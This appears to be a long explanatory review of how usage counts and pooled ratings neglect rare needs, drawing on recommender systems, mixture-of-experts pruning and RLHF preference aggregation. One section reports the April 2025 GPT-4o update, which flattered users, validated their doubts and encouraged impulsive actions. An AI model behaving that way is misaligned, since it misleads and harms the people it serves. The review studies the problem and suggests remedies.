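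The two systems also learned from different data. The retailer's panels relied on views and purchases of the same products and were retrained every three days, so a product with few sales had few chances to appear. Spotify's model predicted podcast tastes from music and wasn't updated during the test, so a feedback loop favoring popular podcasts had no time to build up.

Variety per person and variety overall can move in opposite directions. Holtz and colleagues give the example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If recommendations lead all four to consume both A and B, each person's variety doubles, but the number of items in use falls from four to two. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) had described this effect, in which recommendations introduce each person to new products but often lead different people to the same ones.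 Most of the methods in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) also produced it. The Spotify result resembles the reverse of this example, since each listener's choices narrowed while listeners came to differ more from one another.

The estimated effect of Netflix's recommender also depends on what it is compared with. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices and checked it against a randomised experiment that altered people's recommendations. According to the model, replacing Netflix's system with one based on popularity would reduce engagement by 12%, while replacing it with a simpler form of personalisation would reduce engagement by 4%. Both changes would make viewing less varied.

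According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs, which it treats as proxies for whether members will stay. Such a system can still spread viewing more widely than a list of hits. However, Netflix's recommendations helped moderately popular titles the most and very niche titles less. This fits the theorem that a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items if their audience is small enough.

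### Giving little-seen videos a chance

A platform can interrupt the loop by deliberately showing items it knows little about, which researchers call exploration. Ordinary experiments tend to make exploration look useless or harmful. Showing unfamiliar videos often reduces engagement somewhat at first, and when the test group discovers a good video, the comparison group gets it too because both groups share one catalogue.

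Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users by splitting the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users could see only its own set of videos. In one group, the platform reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had collected enough positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for these slots and had to compete with everything else.

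The team counted only what happened after that point. With reserved slots, 119% more videos passed 100 positive reactions within a week. About 50% more passed 10,000 within three months, with about the same increase at one million and ten million. The usual ranking had therefore failed to surface many videos that large audiences turned out to like.

These results concern rarely seen items, not items that few people need. A video with ten million positive reactions looked niche only because the platform had hardly shown it. A repair guide that 60 people badly need would miss even the lowest threshold of 100, so it would count as a failure in the experiment.

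A second experiment tested whether users benefit from a larger catalogue. For four weeks, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in one group. The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model trained on survey answers, fell, and the loss grew over time. This is some of the best evidence that shrinking a catalogue harms users more than a short test would show. But the team removed videos at random, including popular ones, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a platform removed only the least-watched videos.

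The researchers also tested a way to build exploration into the ranking. The system ranked videos by scores drawn at random from a range around each prediction, rather than by the predictions themselves. The range was wider for videos with less data, so these sometimes drew a high score. Over six weeks, positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were. Users also reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. The benefits of this kind of exploration can evidently outweigh the losses, at least where many people enjoy fresh content.

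### Very active users with niche tastes

People with unusual tastes tend to get worse recommendations, but some of them supply a lot of data. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026) examined public records of location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. They called users niche if the average popularity of the items they chose was below the median for all users. Niche users with above-median activity made up about a quarter of all users but supplied 38.5% to 44.5% of the recorded interactions.

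To measure the value of this data, the team trained a recommender on a random fifth of the users, then retrained it with extra users of one type. They hid some of each person's past choices and checked how many of the hidden choices appeared among the system's top recommendations. Adding very active niche users improved this score for niche users by up to 10%. It also raised the average score across all users more than adding any other type of user did. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of obscure books can help the system find a good match for someone who has reviewed only five.

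The team then gave active users and less popular items more weight in training. With a simple recommendation method, the average score rose by 20.1% and the score for niche users by 23.0%. With a more advanced method, the average score rose by only 1.2%, and it fell slightly on one of the three datasets. A recommender can therefore serve niche tastes better without getting worse for everyone else, although the gain may be small in a system that is already good.

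Liu and colleagues used old records and didn't test their method on live users. Earlier recommendations may have shaped those records, and Chaney and colleagues warn that tests on such data favour systems similar to the one that helped produce it. Liu and colleagues also define niche very broadly, so that it covers about half of all users. For rare needs, the main limitation is that the method depends on people who use unpopular items often. Obscure books have such users, but account recovery doesn't, because people rarely lose access to an account.

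### Variety and value

Nearly all of these studies measure variety or engagement, and variety of entertainment is a poor guide to whether people with an important need can meet it. The Gini coefficient counts every stream equally, whether it is of a comedy episode or a medical podcast for people newly diagnosed with diabetes. If streams of the medical podcast stopped and a little-known comedy gained the same number, the coefficient could stay the same. A rise in concentration can also be harmless. If a shop sells much more coffee and the same number of electrical outlets, its sales become more concentrated, but everyone who needs an outlet still gets one.

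Ranking an item low in a recommendation list also does less damage than removing the item. Someone who knows what they need can usually search for it, and the retailer's customers bought thousands of different products without seeing any recommendations. People who don't know that a suitable item exists are most at risk.

The field experiments provide little evidence about value per use. Lee and Hosanagar counted views and purchases, and Holtz and colleagues state that they did not consider whether users were better off. Su and colleagues came closest to measuring it, but their measure of satisfaction counts each person at most once a day, no matter how much a video was worth to them.

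Field experiments may miss the harm from neglecting rare needs mainly because they measure usage, rather than because their samples are too small. A need that arises once in five years would come up for about one user in 130 during a two-week test, or roughly 6,500 people in an experiment as large as Spotify's. If each of them lost $200 because they couldn't find what they needed, the average loss would be about $1.50 per user, but a count of clicks or streams might show no change. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to find out who had the need and what happened to them.

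## Experiments that remove the least-used parts of AI models

Engineers who shrink AI models can measure a loss more directly than researchers who count clicks and streams. They delete the parts of a model that run least often, then compare the smaller model's score with the original's on the same test. In some models, deleting the least-used quarter of the parts does almost no harm, but deleting the least-used half can leave the model unable to write working code. Engineers can often delete just as many parts with far less damage if they also account for how much each part contributes when it runs.

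### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router scores each of a layer's experts for every token, and only the experts with the highest scores run. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, has 58 such layers with 256 experts each, and eight experts per layer run for each token.

The router also turns the scores of the chosen experts into weights that add up to 1. If g is an expert's weight and f is its output, which is a long list of numbers, then:

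layer output = sum of g × f over the experts that ran

Only a few experts run at a time, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* reports that in one version of the Qwen model, experts hold 116 of the 122 billion parameters and take up about 240 gigabytes. Deleting half of them would free about 115 gigabytes. Every expert in a layer takes up the same amount of memory, however often it runs, so engineers only need to ask which experts the model can best do without.

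Researchers usually delete the same number of experts from each layer, choosing those that score lowest on the sample text. In the simplest version, they don't retrain the model afterwards. When a token would have gone to a deleted expert, the router sends it to the next-best remaining expert.

The damage from deleting an expert depends on how well its replacement does the same job. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of the error comes from the difference between what the deleted expert would have contributed and what its replacement contributes. An expert with a close substitute is safe to delete even if it runs constantly.

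### Three rules for scoring experts

The simplest score is the activation count, n, the number of tokens in the sample on which the expert ran. Another rule adds up the size of the expert's output, ‖f‖, over those tokens. Lasby and colleagues proposed REAP, which multiplies the size of each output by the router's weight and averages the results over only those tokens.

Suppose expert A runs 1,000 times with an average contribution of 0.05, and expert B runs 10 times with an average contribution of 4. Leaving the router's weights aside, the scores are:

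| Rule | Formula | Expert A | Expert B | Expert kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation count | n | 1,000 | 10 | A |
| Summed output | Σ ‖f‖ | 50 | 40 | A |
| REAP | (1/n) × Σ g‖f‖ | 0.05 | 4 | B |

Summing the output is like multiplying the number of uses by the value per use. On this measure A scores only slightly higher than B, although A is used 100 times as often. REAP keeps B because B's average contribution is 80 times as large as A's.

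REAP can make the opposite mistake, since it ignores how often the model uses an expert. If B ran only once, its summed output would drop to 4, compared with A's 50, but its average would still be 4, so REAP would keep it.

Even the sum depends on how a rule measures the size of each effect. *FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2027) squares the effect of each use before averaging over the whole sample. If every use in the example has the average effect, the squares total 2.5 for A (1,000 × 0.05²) and 160 for B (10 × 4²), so B ranks far higher.

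Li and Xu also measure a different effect. The model rescales the combined output to a standard size before passing it to the next layer. A large contribution that points in the same direction as the rest of the output mostly disappears in the rescaling, while an equally large one in another direction changes what the next layer receives. An output's size is therefore only an approximate measure of its importance.

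### What counting loses

*PreMoE* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deleted half of DeepSeek-R1's experts and tested the result on 272 programming problems. The full model solved 69.12% of them. The reduced model solved 66.36% when experts were deleted by the paper's own rule, 27.43% when they were deleted at random, and 5.88% when those with the lowest usage counts were deleted. Deleting by usage count did worse than deleting at random even though the sample text was code, which should have given the experts that matter for coding a high count.

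Pruning by count did much less damage in mathematics, so its harm evidently depends heavily on the task. On a set of 500 problems, the full model scored 96.60%, the model pruned by count scored 88.80%, and the randomly pruned model scored 54.00%.

The team's own rule also relies on usage data, not on the experts' outputs. The router has to pick eight experts for every token, even if only one or two score highly, so many picks have low scores. The rule excludes these weak picks and averages the router's scores for the rest over the whole sample, much as a video site might exclude views that last a few seconds. This rule worked well with the same routing data, so the problem with counting here was that it gave every use equal weight.

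The comparison somewhat favours the new rule, because Pei and colleagues looked for the largest cut at which their own rule lost no more than about a point on average, then tested the other rules at that cut. In a separate comparison on DeepSeek-R1, REAP did just as well, keeping 92.0% of the full model's performance across maths, science and coding, against 91.2% for the new rule.

The damage also depends on how many experts engineers delete. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* gives the percentage of programming problems that three models solved after cuts of different sizes:

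| Model | Nothing deleted | 25% deleted by count | 25% deleted by REAP | 50% deleted by count | 50% deleted by REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 60.6 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 1.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 45.5 | 61.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 65.3 | 32.2 | 64.2 | 3.2 | 49.9 |

Removing a quarter of the experts by usage count worked about as well as REAP in both Qwen models, but GLM-4.5-Air lost half its score. Removing half by count left the smaller Qwen model able to solve almost nothing, while REAP preserved most of its ability. The larger Qwen model still solved 93.2% of a set of maths problems after losing half its experts by count, but only 0.3% after losing 62.5%. A rule that has worked well for small cuts may therefore fail badly at a slightly larger one.

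Part of the reason may be that experts can stand in for one another only while enough of them remain. In the same way, a program with two rarely used ways of exporting a file can safely lose either one, but not both. Experts also work in combination, because each layer adds up the outputs of several. The method in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* scores pairs of experts as well as single ones. At cuts of 40% to 50%, it beat REAP in every test on long software-engineering tasks, by an average of 2.8 points. The paper also compares five rules under 54 conditions, with cuts of 10% to 50%. Counting came last in 43 of them, and REAP came last in 5.

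One experiment deliberately protected rarely used experts. The main method in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* looks for the set of experts that together best reproduce each layer's original output. In one version, errors count for more on tokens that use rarely chosen experts:

weight of a token = sum of 1/n over the experts that ran on it

Each expert adds a total weight of 1, split evenly among the tokens it ran on, so an expert that ran on 10 tokens adds 1/10 to each, and one that ran on 1,000 tokens adds 1/1,000 to each. This weighting improved the test score in 16 of 22 settings, by up to 9 points, and at worst lowered it by about 5 points. Protecting rare uses therefore often raised the average score as well.

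### When a low count is a good guide

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, found that deleting the least-used 25% of experts reduced performance by more than 10%. They tested GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and concluded that rarely used experts hold indispensable knowledge. The loss suggests that the deleted experts were useful, but it doesn't show that usage is a poor basis for choosing which experts to delete, because deleting a different 25% might have reduced performance more.

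The paper also gives a reason why rare use and low value may go together. During training, an expert learns only from the tokens on which it runs, so on average:

number of updates = training steps × chance that the router picks the expert

Over a million steps, an expert with a 10% chance of being selected each time gets about 100,000 updates, and one with a 0.1% chance gets about 1,000. A rarely selected expert can stay rarely selected, as in the feedback loop that hides little-seen videos. But being hidden doesn't make a video worse, whereas the expert may have learned less.

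Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, built low use into their method as a reason to delete. For each expert, the method can either delete it or merge it with a similar one, and looks for the combination with the lowest total cost:

cost of deleting an expert = 0.25 × its share of use

cost of merging it = its share of use × how much its average output differs from that of the group's main expert

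If one expert runs a hundredth as often as another, the method counts deleting it as a hundred times less harmful. To test whether weighting experts by use helped, Huang and colleagues ran the method on Qwen3-30B with every expert's share of use set to the same value. This change lowered the average on multiple-choice tests from 70.46% to 66.77% with 25% fewer experts, and the coding average from 72.13% to 65.62% with 43.75% fewer.

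Usage counts therefore help identify which experts matter. But the experiment doesn't show that counts are enough on their own, because both versions of the method it compared also measure how different the experts are. The total loss from merging an expert is roughly the number of times it runs multiplied by the loss per use, which is larger when its substitute is worse.

Li and Xu accept that frequency predicts damage fairly well at moderate cuts, and their own experiment supports this. They deleted the same number of experts from each layer, choosing them either by how often they ran or by a score that multiplies that frequency by the expert's average squared effect when it runs. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. At a 25% cut, the score beat frequency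 alone on only one of three models, with a perplexity of 8.27 against 8.50. At 50%, it beat frequency alone on all three. The largest gap was on a small model called OLMoE, where perplexity rose from 15.41 to 32.48 with the score and to 49.14 with frequency alone.

Perplexity may understate the loss of a particular skill because it averages over a lot of ordinary text. When Li and Xu removed half of Qwen3-30B's experts, chosen by their own score, perplexity rose only from 9.14 to 10.15, but the share of school maths problems the model solved fell from 88.40% to 69.52%.

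Removing many of a model's experts can do little harm when the model's purpose is known. Lasby and colleagues used REAP to delete half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and accuracy at writing code fell by no more than about 2%. The deleted experts were therefore nearly unnecessary for that task, but this result doesn't show what else they were useful for.

REAP did much worse in Li and Xu's tests than in those by Huang's team. Both groups used it to make a 25% cut to Qwen3-30B, then gave the model the same type of broad multiple-choice exam. The cut model scored 40.33% for Li and Xu and 72.03% for Huang's team, while the full model scored about 78% in both studies. One likely reason for the difference is the sample text, since Li and Xu used Wikipedia articles and Huang's team used a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics.

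### How the sample decides what looks unused

How often an expert is used depends on the text that engineers run through the model. *MoE Pathfinder* (2025) describes an expert that its method selected often for medical exam questions and almost never for school maths problems. An engineer who sampled only school maths would have found that expert almost unused.

The effect can be large. Suppose an expert runs on 20% of the tokens in medical text and on no other tokens. If 1% of the sample is medical, the expert runs on 0.2% of all tokens. In a layer where 8 of 128 experts run at a time, the average is 6.25%, so this expert would be one of the first removed. If the whole sample were medical, it would run more than three times as often as the average expert.

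A small sample can easily miss a need altogether. Huang's team used 32 passages of 2,048 tokens each. If one passage in a thousand calls for a particular skill, a random sample of 32 has only about a 3% chance of including one. Usage data from products can have similar gaps.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, examined which part of a scoring rule makes it most dependent on the sample. They wrote the common rules as versions of one formula:

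score = (1/nᵇ) × Σ gᵅ × ‖f‖ᵝ

Setting b, α and β to 0 gives the activation count. Setting only β to 1 gives the summed output, and setting all three to 1 gives REAP. For four models, the team scored the experts on web text, code and mathematics, and checked how much the lists of lowest-scoring experts agreed. Changing b from 0 to 1, which turns a total into an average, increased the agreement most.

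Liu's team therefore recommends averages for a model that must handle many different tasks, and says that counts can help when engineers know the task in advance. Their own averaging rules also leave out the router's weights. Across 16 tests of coding, writing, maths and general knowledge, these rules beat the strongest earlier rule by an average of 4.0 points.

Averaging reduces the dependence on the sample but does not remove it. If an expert never runs on the sample, it has no values to average. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* compares REAP's deletion lists for two kinds of sample, coding exercises and records of AI agents repairing software. Of all the experts on either list, only about 61% were on both, although both samples were about programming. Lists made from different samples of the same kind overlapped by more than 95% on average.

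Engineers can also decide how much each subject should count. Pei and colleagues built a general-purpose version of DeepSeek-R1 by scoring the experts separately for each subject and giving every subject equal weight, regardless of how much text it supplied. With half the experts removed, this version solved 65.07% of the programming problems, close to the 66.36% solved by the version pruned for coding alone. The approach worked less well on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, where the general version solved 54.04% and the coding version 65.07%. The method also protects only the subjects that engineers think to include.

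Other evidence suggests that the choice of sample matters less than these results imply. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b using samples of different sizes, languages and subjects. Increasing the sample beyond a small number of passages brought no consistent benefit. With moderate pruning, an English sample worked well for tests in all seven languages they tried. With heavier pruning, performance fell faster when the sample and test were in different languages. Some pruned versions beat the original. On a general-knowledge exam, a version pruned using ordinary web text scored 61.7%, compared with 56.3% for the original.

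These results are a reason not to assume that every deleted expert was needed by someone. But Salim and colleagues chose experts by how well the remaining ones reproduced the layer's output, which is probably less sensitive to the sample than counting. Their seven languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Russian, which all have very many speakers, so the study can't show what happens to a language or subject that is rare in the model's training data.

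### From experts to product features

Deleting experts is a cleaner test of removal by usage count than most companies could run on their products. All the experts in a layer take up the same amount of memory, and engineers can delete different sets from identical copies of a model while keeping the original. The experiments show that a rarely used part can matter a great deal, and that usage counts alone are a poor way to choose which half of a system to remove.

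But a company reviewing its features may drop only a few at a time, which is closer to the small cuts after which several models still worked. Customers can also complain, pay more or leave, and a router has no equivalent to these responses.

The tests also give every question equal weight. In a set of 272 programming problems, each counts for about 0.37 percentage points of the score, whether the program sorts holiday photos or controls an insulin pump. The scores measure how many tasks a model can still do but not how much people need them.

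A rarely used expert is not the same as a rarely used ability. A request in a little-spoken language might rely mainly on heavily used experts, and a common request might occasionally need a rarely used one. Researchers therefore have to test rare cases separately to find out whether shrinking a model harms them.

### Rare cases in compressed models

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment of this kind on networks that recognise images. The team pruned the networks by setting the weakest connections to zero, without measuring how often any part was used, and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, removing half the connections lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but in 170 categories accuracy changed by significantly more or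 less than the average. With 90% of connections removed, average accuracy was 72.60% and there were 637 such categories.

Some of these differences are due to chance. With 1,000 categories and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about 50 would pass the test even if pruning affected every category equally. The 68 categories that Hooker and colleagues found at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence, but 170 and 637 are far too many to explain by chance. Compared with the average, the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

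The team then looked at individual photographs that the pruned networks usually classified differently from the original networks. Eighty-five people examined a sample and found that 20% of these photographs had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. These photographs also more often showed several objects, or something easily confused with a similar category. Pruning therefore did the most damage on unusual and difficult images, though some of them had no clear correct answer.

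Storing every connection less precisely damaged categories less unevenly than removing connections did. The most aggressive version Hooker's team tried affected 119 categories and left average accuracy at 76.46%. Where engineers can reduce the resources that every part of a model uses, they may not need to choose which parts to delete.

ImageNet's categories are fairly similar in size, so it is a poor test of what happens to rare categories. Medical images are a better test. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, used collections of chest X-rays and skin lesion images. Of the 78,506 X-ray training images, 44,625 showed no disease, 507 times as many as the 88 that showed pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest). A network that always answered "no" for this condition would be right on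 99.9% of the images, so the team measured how well a network picks out the images with each condition.

The experiments covered every combination of two network designs, four pruning methods and 20 levels of pruning from 0% to 95%. Each combination was run three times on each of the two collections, for a total of 960 runs. In general, the rarer the condition, the less pruning it took to reduce performance on it by 20%. Rare conditions also tended to lose more performance at the highest level of pruning. There were exceptions, and results for any one rare condition are uncertain because the test data contained few cases of it. For example, one of the X-ray conditions had only 55 test images.

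Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise a common disease but only a few ways to recognise a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove something the rare disease depends on. They didn't test this explanation directly. All four pruning methods harmed recognition of rare diseases more, including one that removed connections at random, though the best method protected rare conditions much better than random pruning did. Pruning can therefore harm rare cases more even when nobody uses rarity to decide what to remove.

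## Training AI on averaged user ratings

A model can lose a rare ability during training as well as through later pruning. Companies train chat models partly on ratings pooled from many people. These ratings measure how often people prefer one answer to another, but not how much the difference matters to them.

### How ratings shape answers

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

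1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. Engineers train a separate "reward model" to give every answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. They adjust the chat model so that it produces higher-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour.

Reward models usually rely on this formula, where g is A's score minus B's score:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

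If g is 0, the formula predicts an even split, and if g is 2.2, it predicts that A wins 90% of the time. Each answer gets a single score, as if all raters had the same tastes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, discusses this assumption as one of the method's challenges. Thumbs-up ratings have a similar limit, since they don't record whether an answer was slightly useful or saved someone thousands of dollars.

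Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the ratings but is missing from the reward model's data. In their hypothetical example, a company's AI assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. Most students benefit slightly, but the few who need the grant may not find out how they can afford college.

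Suppose 90% of users gain 1 unit from answer A, which leaves out the grant, and nothing from answer B, which covers only the grant. The other 10% gain 50 units from B and nothing from A. A third answer, C, gives the usual advice and adds a sentence about the grant, so each group gets 90% of its best result. If everyone picks whichever answer is better for them, the results are:

| Answer | Benefit to the 90% | Benefit to the 10% | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won |
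|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| B | 0 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| C | 0.9 | 45 | 5.31 | 50% |

C is the best answer on average and only slightly annoys the majority. It still loses to A nine times out of ten, because a slight annoyance counts as much as missing out on college money.

The last column is the Borda count, named after a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks below them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if there is enough data and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

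Adjusting the chat model can then widen the gap. If λ is how strongly engineers hold the model to its original behaviour, the best trade-off between A and B is:

odds of giving A after training = odds before × e^(g/λ)

Suppose the original model gave answers A and B equally often, and A's score is 2.2 higher than B's. The trained model then gives A 90% of the time at λ = 1 and about 99% at λ = 0.5. As a result, an answer that one rater in ten needs may almost never appear.

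The Borda count can rank an answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its Borda count is 60%. Y loses to X but beats Z five to nothing, so its Borda count is 70% and it comes first. Y still comes first even if the three who prefer X care far more than the two who prefer Y.

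### When pooling works

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed a condition under which preference training does rank answers by average benefit. Roughly, people's opinions of each answer must vary around its average in the same way, so that no answer divides people much more than another. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because the grant is worth a great deal to a few students and nothing to the rest.

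No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. If B were worth 5 units to the minority instead of 50, its average benefit would be 0.5 and A would be better, but raters would make the same choices in both cases.

Real people who barely care which option they get often choose almost at random, which gives people with strong preferences more influence. In the grant example, B would beat A if fewer than about 56% of the majority picked A. Pooled ratings can therefore still reflect a rare need if most other people are indifferent to it, but are less likely to if meeting that need mildly inconveniences them.

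Needs that all users share are less likely to be lost when ratings are averaged. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which users all preferred safe behaviour but had different goals, and the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it gave too much reward to the majority's goal.

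Giving more weight to strong preferences also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Ignoring how strong preferences are limits how much any one rater can sway the result, although raters can still gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count.

### Experiments with divided raters

To check the theory, Siththaranjan's team simulated options with average values from 0 to 1. Everyone agreed on the value of any option below 0.8. An option at 0.8 or above was worth either double its average or zero, with equal probability. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which gives the same score to the option with an average value of 1 and an option worth only 0.45.

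The team then used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless they were. The researchers trained a reward model on both halves without indicating which standard applied to each comparison, then tested it on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chat models into giving harmful answers. The model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness ratings.

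To address this, they predicted a range of possible scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end. One version cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The method can detect disagreement, but it can't measure which side has more at stake. In the grant example, it might penalize useful information simply because raters disagree about it.

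In a small experiment reported in *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. The data came from simulated users, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not learn to keep them short, even though the majority was largely indifferent to length.

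In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played the part of users with different preferences, and the team measured how often one reward model correctly predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the reward model was slightly less accurate for the minority than random guessing, which would be right half the time. The team also used such reward models to train the chat model Tulu2-7B. At 10:1, the minority's preferred style won only 45% to 46% of comparisons with the original chat model in all three pairs of groups tested. Training apparently left the minority worse off than no training, though each test used only 50 questions.

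To fix this, Chakraborty and colleagues sort users into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each group, and then train the chat model to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst. This raised the minorities' win rates to between 56% and 60%, and the majorities did slightly better too.

Helping the worst-off group, however, is a different goal from raising the average. In the grant example, a system designed to help the worst-off group, given only A and B as options and the correct value of each, would give everyone A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time. Each group would then gain 0.98 units on average, whereas giving everyone B would produce an overall average gain of 5.

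### How large the shortfall can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how far preference training can fall short of the best possible average benefit to users. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any allowed model could give to the average benefit the trained model gives. A distortion of 5 means that users may get, on average, only a fifth of the possible benefit.

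They put benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β for how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. If each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This limit is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10. It rises with β because the randomness in people's choices carries information about how much they care. People who care little choose nearly at random and people who care a lot hardly ever do, but this difference disappears as choices become more reliable.

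The proof relies on a small minority with a strong need. At β = 10, suppose 4.8% of users gain 1 unit from a special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gains 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the minority almost always picks it and the majority picks it 47.5% of the time. Overall, users split evenly, just as they do between two ordinary answers, so the comparisons don't show that the special answer is worth about five times as much on average.

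RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most about 25 at β = 10 if nothing restricts how far the model may move from its original behaviour, but they didn't show that it gets that high. With such a restriction, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning, an alternative, looks for a mix of answers that no other allowed mix would beat on average, and its distortion never exceeds the minimum. But it uses the same comparisons, so it would still choose A in the grant example. These figures are all worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

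Researchers can avoid the problem by asking raters how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that an answer that corrects a spelling mistake and one that corrects dangerous medical advice may both win nearly every comparison. They asked five people how much they would pay for the better answer in more than 25,000 pairs. In one test, the raters also said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured that model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

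The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a real chat model on the data. The model favoured the better answer about as often with either method (51.6% and 51.1%). When they gave more weight to pairs on which raters would pay more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The raters didn't spend real money. The researchers recommend rescaling each person's amounts to a common spread. After rescaling, a student could still mark the grant as far more important than other topics, but the data wouldn't show whether one student had more at stake overall than another.

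### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

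OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

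Usage signals can therefore agree and still be misleading. The training ratings and the user trial both recorded how people reacted at the time, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a problem that the ratings had helped to cause. Flattery can appeal to most users while harming them, so this case differs from the neglect of a minority. It is closer to the engagement models in which people keep consuming something that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

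### Finding out who is asking

The conflict in the grant example largely disappears if the assistant knows which students might qualify. Giving A to the 90% and B to the 10% would produce an average benefit of 5.9, more than giving everyone the same answer could. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that some users are in the minority in several ways at once, such as in how formal and how detailed they like answers. If 20% of people are in the minority on each of three unrelated preferences, nearly half are in the minority on at least one.

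*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tested a method that accounts for the groups a user belongs to. The test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The best single mix of coffees for the worst-served group would have given it 1.28 times the benefit it got from population-wide Nash learning. The group-based method lowered this ratio to 1.08. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so population-wide Nash learning was worse for the worst-served group than no training.

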